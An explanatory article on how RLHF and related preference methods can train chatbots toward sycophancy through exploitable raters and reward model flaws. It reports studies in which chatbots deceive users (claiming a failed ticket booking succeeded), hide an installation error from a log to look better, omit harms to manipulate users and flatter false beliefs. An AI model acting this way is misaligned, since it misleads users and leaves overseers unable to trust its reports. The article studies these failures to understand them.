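# Exploitable raters and reward model flaws in preference-based fine-tuning

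## How ratings become a model's behaviour

Preference-based fine-tuning is the stage of a chatbot's training in which a developer adjusts a language model so that people rate its answers more highly. By then the model has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually to imitate a smaller set of good answers. Raters add a judgement of which of two fluent answers is better. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

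Preference-based fine-tuning trains a chatbot to give answers that get high ratings, which are only a proxy for quality. Some people, called exploitable raters, will reward a false or harmful answer if it flatters or misleads them. The reward model, the software that learns to predict ratings, can also have flaws. Training can lead the chatbot to give answers that score well because of either weakness.

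### One question, from prompt to update

Suppose a café owner describes her plan for a second branch to a chatbot and asks whether it is sound. The plan is unsound because the new rent would use up the profit. The developer draws several answers from the language model being trained, called the policy. The answers differ because the policy assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software picks each word at random according to those probabilities. Answer A points out the problem with the rent. Answer B admires her courage and tells her to sign the lease.

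A rater then compares the answers. A rater is anyone whose judgement of an answer is used in training, paid or not. In the 2019 experiments, the rater picked the best of four answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. Suppose the rater of the café answers prefers B.

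Having people rate every answer the policy writes during training would be too expensive, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

Raters take no part in the next stage. The policy answers a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes much the same loop for ChatGPT, except that the score combines several reward signals with different weights, including whether the answer is correct and whether users like it.

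### From a choice to a number

A rater's choice says only "B rather than A". To turn such choices into scores, developers typically use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r is the reward, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 1.5 and A a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses B, the flattering answer, is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores changes no prediction, because only the difference counts. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the answers their contractors had written averaged 0.

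Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the café example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks B and 1.31 if the rater picks A, and the less expected choice moves the scores further.

A reward model can fit its ratings only so well, because raters disagree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training set with 72.4% accuracy, and those of held-out contractors with 69.6%. These figures measure agreement on preferences rather than the truth of answers, so a reward model that correctly predicts a flattered rater's choice counts as accurate.

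### The penalty for moving away

The policy does not simply maximise the score. The usual objective is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ base policy)

where x is the question, y is the policy's answer, and the base policy is the model as it was before this training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the base policy's. For each answer, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one; the divergence is the average of these values over the answers that the policy now gives. The number β sets the price of moving.

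*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two main reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for the kinds of answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason applied to InstructGPT, because most of its comparisons involved answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The further the policy moved, the less its scores were based on anything a rater had seen. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls the penalty the main tool used in practice against overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

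The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula. It multiplies the base policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the café owner, the base policy gives B, the flattering one, 10% of the time, and B scores one point more than A. With β at 1, the odds of B rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, so B appears 23% of the time. With β at 0.5 it appears 45% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it appears more than 99.9% of the time.

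A high β slows the drift towards flattery, but it would also slow a drift towards candour, because KL divergence measures how far the model has moved, not whether it has improved.

### Four ways of optimising

The standard algorithm for RLHF is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The current policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse the result was than expected and adjusts the probabilities of the words accordingly. A "clip" in the formula limits how far one update can move the policy from its previous version, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the base policy.

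In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers to the same question, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one. This leaves the policy unchanged, but a flaw in the reward model can still affect which answer is kept. If the base policy flatters the café owner one time in ten, 16 draws have an 81% chance of containing at least one flattering answer, and the reward model in the example would rank a flattering answer first whenever one appeared.

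Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. They start from the exact form of the best policy and solve it for the reward, which gives

r(x, y) = β × log(policy probability / base policy probability) + a term that depends only on the question

In a comparison between two answers to the same question, the last term cancels, leaving the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the policy's own probabilities. A developer can therefore fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, and the base policy in the ratio takes the place of the KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler and more stable training, and Lambert lists recent open models that use it, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. The method does not protect against exploitable raters. The reward is now implicit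 in the policy, but the policy still learns to flatter when raters pick flattering answers.

All of these methods normally start from comparisons, but Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a verdict of good or bad on single answers, which is what a thumbs-up button produces. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based the method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. For each answer, KTO takes the logarithm of the same probability ratio as DPO, compares it with a reference point that estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved, and passes the difference through a sigmoid. The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so an answer whose ratio is already extreme has almost no further influence. This helps to filter out mislabelled examples, though Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it can also discard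 correct examples that are hard to learn.

In its developers' tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, it did so even after they discarded up to 90% of the good examples. This makes KTO practical for a company that has millions of casual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but few careful comparisons.

### Where the score goes wrong

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure, which for the café owner is whether the advice is sound. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Researchers don't all use "true" reward in this sense. Ethayarajh and colleagues, for instance, use it for the hidden preference behind raters' choices, so by their definition a rater who falls for flattery has made no mistake.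 A discussion of exploitable raters needs the stricter definition, which allows for raters misjudging quality.

There are two steps between an answer's quality and its score, and either can fail. If a rater prefers the worse of two answers, the flaw is in the rater. If the reward model gives a high score to an answer that raters would have rejected, the flaw is in the reward model. Lambert quotes an over-optimised model that just repeated the word "Javascript", which a rater would be very unlikely to choose.

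One can tell whether a flaw lies in the raters or in the reward model by showing the raters the high-scoring answer again. The two flaws need different repairs. Lambert, drawing on a 2023 talk by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, lists two ways a reward model can misjudge: it may be unable to represent the raters' preferences fully, or it may fit accidents of the sample it learned from. A larger network can help with the first and more data with the second. If the flaw is in the raters, either repair would only make the reward model reproduce their mistake more faithfully.

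### Sycophancy, deception and manipulation

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call it "feedback gaming" when a policy gets good ratings by influencing or deceiving the rater. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person, such as a change in their values. Their experiments with simulated users include examples of the main kinds of feedback gaming.

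Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when accuracy or sound judgement requires a different response. In one set of conversations, the user's question revealed a political opinion, and the trained chatbot strongly endorsed it, however extreme it was.

Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. In another set, the user wanted to book a ticket, the booking software returned an error that the user could not see, and the chatbot said the booking had gone through.

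Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found no agreed definition of manipulation and described it along four dimensions: the system's incentives, its intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm. They treat deception as a special case, since a person can be manipulated using only true statements. A chatbot in the simulations did something similar with users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. It left out the bad consequences, and more of those users went ahead.

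Intent is the difficult part of these definitions because researchers have no agreed way to establish it in a language model. Training does not depend on intent; the update strengthens whatever scored well, whether or not anything like a plan produced it. Carroll and colleagues say an incentive exists whenever a behaviour raises the reward during training. That incentive may have no effect, for instance if the policy never produces the behaviour.

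### Paid annotators and users

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. They wrote detailed instructions for the contractors and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors mostly judged answers to other people's questions, and had to guess what those people had wanted. A user who rates an answer to her own question knows what she wanted. She also does it for free, which is one reason companies are interested in user ratings. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal for a ChatGPT update in April 2025. But no one has screened the user or told her to put accuracy before encouragement, and the plan she is discussing with the model is her own.

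The two kinds of rater also differ in how much the policy's input reveals about them. When an annotator rates the answer, the input is someone else's question and usually contains nothing about the annotator. The policy can then gain only from tricks that work on annotators on average, as Williams and colleagues point out. When the user rates the answer, the input is the rater's own message. The café owner's wording may show how badly she wants to hear yes, and training can produce one answer for messages like hers and a franker one for messages that sound sceptical. The input can also reveal something about annotators if they hold the conversation themselves, as some did for an assistant that Anthropic trained in 2022.

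## Why raters reward the wrong answers

Raters may prefer the worse of two answers because they like being agreed with, or because they have to judge advice before anyone knows how it turned out. They may not see everything the model did, or may lack the time or knowledge to check it. Stress or tiredness may also affect their choices. Averaging over many raters can reduce errors that differ from one rater to the next, but not errors that nearly all raters share.

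### A liking for agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which analyzed 15,000 comparisons from the ratings behind Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that the rater would choose an answer.

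The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen comparisons, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. The effects were modest, with no single feature changing the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, but these two preferences conflict when the user is wrong, because an answer can't then both agree with her and be true.

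In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer, which agreed convincingly with the user, higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Five crowd workers also compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

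The sycophantic answers in this test were unusually persuasive, because each was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 drafts. The percentages therefore overstate how often an ordinary wrong answer would win. But the crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the test left out the appeal of answers that confirm a rater's own views.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied people who received advice about their own behaviour. They first compared 11 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, with human advisers, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. In 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed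 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature. The tests ran from March to August 2025, according to the 2025 preprint of the same title, so the figures describe that generation of models.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States measured how people rate sycophantic answers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four Reddit disputes and read an answer that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two Reddit experiments and 0.46 in the live chats. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

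A gap of 0.46 points is small compared with the differences between participants. The published confidence interval implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of the other one about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. They described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. In one of the written experiments, half the participants believed a person had written the answer and half believed an AI had. Those who believed an AI had written it trusted it less, but the flattery swayed them just as much.

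However, the experiments compared approval with disapproval, not with balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as morally unacceptable. They did not include a neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral answers as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from a dislike of condemnation. The live conversations also concerned deliberately ambiguous conflicts, so participants who preferred the approving chatbot may sometimes have been right. The written disputes avoid this problem because Reddit readers had already judged the poster to be in the wrong, and participants preferred the sycophantic answer by a larger margin in those disputes.

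Raters may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and only some forms of sycophancy increased during it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. That further training includes imitating written answers as well as learning from preferences, so the difference can't be attributed to ratings alone.

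### Ratings given too early

Even a careful rater who dislikes flattery may reward bad advice if its flaw only shows up later. For example, a café owner can give a thumbs-up tonight to an answer that flatters her plan to open a second branch, but the new rent won't use up her profit until after the branch has opened.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the answers right after reading them or finishing the chat, when the advice had already changed what they intended to do. After the live chats, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The changes were larger in the written disputes, where willingness to repair fell by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault,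 compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

People who rate a conversation straight away have felt the pleasure of hearing "you were right" but not the damage that a missing apology later does to the friendship. Part of that damage is to the friend, who never rates the conversation. The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show how many relationships suffered or whether participants would have lowered their ratings a month later.

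### Actions the rater cannot see

A chatbot that searches the web or runs software does work that the user never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches a policy in this situation. They assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and tends to prefer whichever outcome has the higher expected reward under that belief. The policy then learns to maximise how good its work looks. The two quantities are related by

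apparent reward = true reward + overestimation − underestimation

where overestimation is the average amount by which the rater overrates the policy's work, and underestimation is the average amount by which she underrates it.

Lang and colleagues use this to define two failures, both measured against a reference policy, here the one with the highest true reward. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation and a higher apparent reward than the reference. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation but a lower true reward than the reference, because it puts too much effort into proving that its work was good. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

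They prove that if ratings favour a policy that is not truly the best, and the best policy does not look best to the rater, the favoured policy must show at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. The result follows from the formula because the favoured policy has a lower true reward than the best one but a higher apparent reward, so the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

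In one example of deceptive inflation, an assistant tries to install a program called CUDA and the rater sees only a log. Suppose that not trying earns 0 points, a failed installation earns −5, and a failed installation with the error message suppressed earns −6. If the assistant suppresses the error, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if it had never tried. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely will value the silent log at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3, and an honest error message at −5. Training therefore favours hiding the error, even though its true reward is −6. With these rewards, training favours showing the error only when the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

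The example of overjustification involves another package, NumPy. A successful installation earns 5 points, a failed one −1 and a skipped one 0. The normal settings record only errors, so a successful installation and a skipped one leave the same log. The assistant can also produce a long log that proves success, but the rater dislikes reading it; suppose that this costs 1 point. If the installation works half the time, the three options have these average rewards:

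| What the assistant does | True reward | Apparent reward, sceptical rater | Apparent reward, trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The sceptical rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log means success. Her ratings train the assistant to produce the long log, a form of overjustification that earns half a point less true reward than the normal log. The trusting rater puts the chance at 90%, and her ratings train the assistant to skip the installation, which is deceptive inflation. The normal installation never looks best to a rater, however much she trusts silent logs, because skipping it gives the same silent log without the risk of a visible failure.

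These results come from theory and small simulations in which the researchers specified the rater's beliefs. They leave out the simpler case in which the assistant falsely tells the user that a task succeeded, as it did with ticket bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulations. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved would judge it correctly on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic.

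### Too little time or expertise

Sometimes raters can see both answers in full and still cannot tell which is better. Sharma and colleagues barred their crowd workers from using the internet or other fact-checking tools, to imitate raters judging subjects outside their expertise. Raters who do not know whether a claim is true have to go by how convincing each answer sounds. In some versions of the analysis of Anthropic's ratings, an authoritative, assertive tone predicted a rater's choice more strongly than any other feature, including agreement with the user. The regression controlled for truthfulness, so raters were rewarding the tone itself.

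Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much a better judge would reduce sycophancy. They told a model to write sycophantic answers, sampled 4,096 for each misconception and had a judge pick the best. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, about 25% of the chosen answers to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, presumably because some sets of answers contained no correction. With the Claude 2 reward model as the judge, about 75% were sycophantic. The reward model therefore often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

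Time limits have a similar effect, since a rater with a few minutes cannot read a log of thousands of lines or test a long program. Lang and colleagues expect the problem to grow as assistants take on more complex tasks. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that training can produce deceptive behaviour when evaluators have limited time.

### The rater's state

The same rater may choose differently after six hours of work than after one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful or distressing working conditions may alter which answers raters reward. They call a sustained, systematic change of this kind a rater state shift. A rater state confound is a recorded choice that reflects the rater's state rather than a stable judgement of the answers. Correlated rater state bias occurs when shared working conditions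 push many raters' choices in the same direction.

One adaptation of the Bradley-Terry model lets the reward depend on the rater's state and averages the choice probabilities over all the states in the data. Suppose a rested rater scores a soothing answer half a point below a candid one, while a strained rater scores it one point above. The rested rater picks the soothing answer 38% of the time and the strained rater 73% of the time. If strained raters produce a fifth of the ratings, the soothing answer wins 45% of comparisons. If they produce three fifths, it wins 59%, and the reward model learns to score it higher than the candid one.

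If raters' states vary independently around their normal judgement, the effects average out as ratings accumulate. But if a stressful schedule keeps most raters strained for months, collecting more ratings from the same period will not remove the bias. Correlation between raters also makes the data less informative. By a standard statistical formula, 100 ratings with a correlation of 0.1 between them are only about as informative as nine independent ones.

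So far this is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Preference datasets often include timestamps but usually don't record a rater's workload, breaks or earlier tasks, so outsiders can't easily check the hypothesis.

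### What averaging can remove

Suppose five raters compare the same two answers and the developer accepts the majority's choice. If each rater independently has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, the majority is right 84% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because the worse answer is more appealing, the majority is right 32% of the time. Adding raters helps when their mistakes are scattered, but it makes the wrong result more likely when most of them lean towards the same wrong answer.

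The error of preferring agreement seems to be widely shared. Cheng and colleagues tested whether demographics, personality, use of AI or attitudes towards it changed the effect of sycophancy on participants' ratings and trust, and none did so significantly. Attitudes did affect how participants judged themselves in one written experiment, where sycophancy did more to convince those with a positive attitude towards AI that they were right. Still, a developer who screened raters by these traits would have little reason to expect a group immune to flattery. The finding is about averages, so it does not show that every participant was equally drawn to the sycophantic answers.

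Hidden actions also affect everyone who sees the same log. Raters may differ in how much they trust a silent log, but averaging their beliefs does not reveal what happened. In the NumPy example, a rater halfway between the sceptical and the trusting one would put the chance of success at 50%, and skipping the installation would still look best, at 2.5 points. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help either, because Lang and colleagues' proof already assumes an unlimited number of them.

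Expertise varies more between raters. An accountant might notice a problem with the café owner's rent that most people would miss. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to reduce sycophancy. This should work where most raters know the answer, or where those who don't are guessing at random. It fails if the uninformed majority tends to prefer the more confident answer and outvotes the accountant. Foresight varies too, because someone who has opened a second branch before can better predict consequences that nobody has seen yet.

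Averaging over raters also requires several people to judge the same answer. Paid annotators can do this, but a user is normally the only person who rates her own conversation. A company can pool her thumbs-up with those of other users, but they will have rated answers to different questions.

### How common exploitable raters are

There seems to be no published estimate of how many paid annotators or users are exploitable. Sharma and colleagues' 95% and 45% are shares of misconceptions on which a reward model preferred the sycophantic answer, not shares of people. Cheng and colleagues' 9 to 15% is a difference between average ratings. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so we can't tell from the data how many would have chosen the sycophantic one over the other. It matters a lot to a developer whether sycophancy raised nearly everyone's rating by about half a point or raised 15%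 of participants' ratings by three points and left the rest unchanged, but either could have produced the 0.46-point gap in the live chats.

The figure is missing partly because researchers have mostly studied the models. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found five main ways of measuring sycophancy, but no evaluation of how people perceive the answers. Cheng and colleagues' experiments partly fill that gap.

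Some people may be far more exploitable than the average participant in an experiment. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which users continued conversations for longer when chatbots endorsed their delusions. This is a correlation, and people with stronger delusions may talk for longer and so receive more endorsements. The finding also doesn't show how common exploitable users are, and neither do the simulations by Williams and colleagues, who chose the share of such users themselves.

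Any estimate of this share would depend on the answers used to test people. The crowd workers who recognised an easy misconception were less reliable on a hard one, and the café owner might recognise flattery about her cooking but not about her business plan. To measure the share properly, researchers would need to show the same people many pairs of answers that experts had already ranked, including some about the raters' own lives, and record how often each person chose the worse answer.

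## How a small share of raters can shift the reward model

Suppose researchers ran such a test and found that 2% of raters were exploitable. How much those raters affect the reward model depends on what everyone else chooses. Take a prompt in which a user states a false belief, and two answers, one that agrees with her and one that corrects her. The exploitable raters choose the agreeing answer 95% of the time, and the others choose it 20% of the time. The reward model learns from the choices without knowing who made them, so what counts is the pooled rate:

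0.02 × 95% + 0.98 × 20% = 21.5%

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in reward between the two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the first. Without the exploitable raters, the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer would be 20 to 80, and the difference would be −1.39. The exploitable raters raise it to −1.30. The correction still scores much higher, so training would still push the chatbot towards correcting the user.

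### When a minority decides

The result changes if the other raters are nearly indifferent. If they choose the agreeing answer 49.5% of the time, the pooled rate is 50.4%, and the difference in reward goes from −0.02 to +0.02. Both differences are small, but the sign determines which answer becomes more likely during training, and a low KL penalty magnifies the effect. With β at 0.1, the exploitable raters turn an 18% fall in the odds of the agreeing answer into an 18% rise.

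The closer the other raters are to a tie, the fewer exploitable raters it takes to tip the balance:

| How often the other raters choose the agreeing answer | Share of comparisons that exploitable raters must supply |
|---|---|
| 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 18% |
| 45% | 10% |
| 49% | 2.2% |

Near-ties are most likely on questions that raters find hard to judge, such as the harder misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues tested.

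A few votes can reverse a near-tie on a public leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by applying the Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between pairs of answers. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that dropping the most influential 0.003% of votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. This is a worst case, and dropping the same number at random would normally have far less effect. Reward models also differ from leaderboards in that they have to score every answer rather than give each chatbot a single score. Rankings from another benchmark, MT-bench, were harder to overturn, probably because it uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts.

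Exploitable raters can decide the result on one kind of prompt even if they are rare overall. If they supply half the comparisons on it, the pooled rate is 57.5% and the difference in reward is +0.30, even though the other raters clearly prefer the correction. For 2% of users to supply half the ratings, they would have to rate such conversations 49 times as often as other users on average, which could happen with a rare subject. If 5% of exploitable users asked a chatbot to confirm that their neighbours were spying on them, and only 0.1% of other users did, the exploitable users would supply just over half of the ratings on that subject.

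The reward model takes the question as input, so it can learn to favour agreement on this subject alone. The developer might see almost no change in the overall figures. The policy can also distinguish between users if their messages reveal which of them are exploitable.

### Measuring the raters' bias

Real ratings cover many different answers, and the pooled rate varies from pair to pair. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define a single measure of the raters' bias on a given prompt. They take a prompt that conveys a false belief and sort the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. They then look only at mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind, because a comparison between two agreeing answers says nothing about whether raters prefer agreement to correction. Their measure is

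B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. Answers that the base policy gives more often count for more in the average. If every mixed pair had the same pooled rate, B would be −1.30 in the first example above, +0.02 in the near-tie and +0.30 for the rare subject.

Shapira and colleagues ask when this bias produces a mean reward gap, meaning that agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones. They first prove that the gap is positive exactly when B is positive, provided that the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula for some set of scores. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The loss is then lowest when the predicted probabilities match the raters' actual ones, which requires the difference in reward within each pair to equal the log-odds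 of the raters' choice. Averaging these differences over the mixed pairs gives a gap of exactly B.

B averages log-odds rather than counting wins, so it can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat a correction 60% of the time, while one in ten is so gushing that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09. The reward model would favour correction on average, and a developer who only counted how often raters chose agreement would get the direction wrong.

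Pooled ratings from different groups usually don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, even if each group's ratings do. A second theorem covers this case:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and δ is set so that all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If those probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the last term is 0.02/0.09, or about 0.22, and the reward model must favour agreement when B is above that. The rare subject's pooled rate of 57.5% meets this condition, but the near-tie's 50.4% does not.

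If B is positive but below the threshold, the theorem does not determine whether the reward gap is positive or negative. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. The raters in this case usually choose the second answer over the fourth, the fourth over the third, and the third over the second, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

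B depends on what each user believes, so it can be positive for prompts on both sides of the same argument. A developer who collects equal numbers of prompts from each side may therefore still get a reward model that favours agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might have this bias. A rater may choose the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or she may share the belief and choose the answer that matches it. The second should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as a user does when she clicks a thumbs-up button. They conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models than ratings from separate annotators, but they do not test this.

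One study measured how often existing reward models favour agreement with the user. Each prompt combined a factual question with either a user's wrong guess or a user's challenge to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

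Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may come from style, because they used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and the agreeing ones may also have been more encouraging or more assertive. The scores also can't show how many raters were responsible, because a slight bias in most raters and a strong bias in a few can give the same B.

### Disagreement the reward model cannot see

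In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not part of the reward model's input. Whether a rater is exploitable is one example. Others could be her income, the instructions she was following or, if Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right about working conditions, how strained she was that day.

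The main example is a chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. Most of the customers who rate it have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer worth 1 point less to 80% of raters and 20 points more to the other 20%. The mention adds 3.2 points on average, but an answer that includes it wins only 20% of comparisons against one that doesn't, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower. A comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how much the choice mattered to her. A rater who loves flattery therefore adds no more to the pooled rate than one who only slightly prefers it but picks it just as reliably. Siththaranjan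 and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

They also prove that the reward model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers.

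The Borda count can fail to pick an answer that would beat every other answer head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the failures that reward models inherit. Suppose the café owner gets a candid answer, a flattering one and an off-topic one. Sixty per cent of raters rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the flattering answer first, the off-topic one second and the candid one last.

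| Answer | Against candid | Against flattering | Against off-topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flattering | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Off-topic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The candid answer wins both of its comparisons, but the flattering answer has the highest average win rate because every rater prefers it to the off-topic one. The reward model would therefore score the flattering answer highest, even though 60% of raters prefer the candid one.

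With more bad answers in the comparison, a smaller minority can decide the result. Suppose everyone ranks k bad answers below the flattering one, and the minority ranks all of them above the candid one. The flattering answer then comes first once the minority exceeds 1/(k + 2) of raters, which is a third with one bad answer and just under 2% with 49. This case is extreme because few raters would prefer 49 bad answers to a candid one, and developers don't spread comparisons evenly over every possible answer. But the other answers in the dataset can still affect how much influence a minority has.

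Flattery can distort the ranking because it raises the ratings of one kind of answer. Hidden context does not distort the ranking if it only adds the same kind of random noise to every answer.

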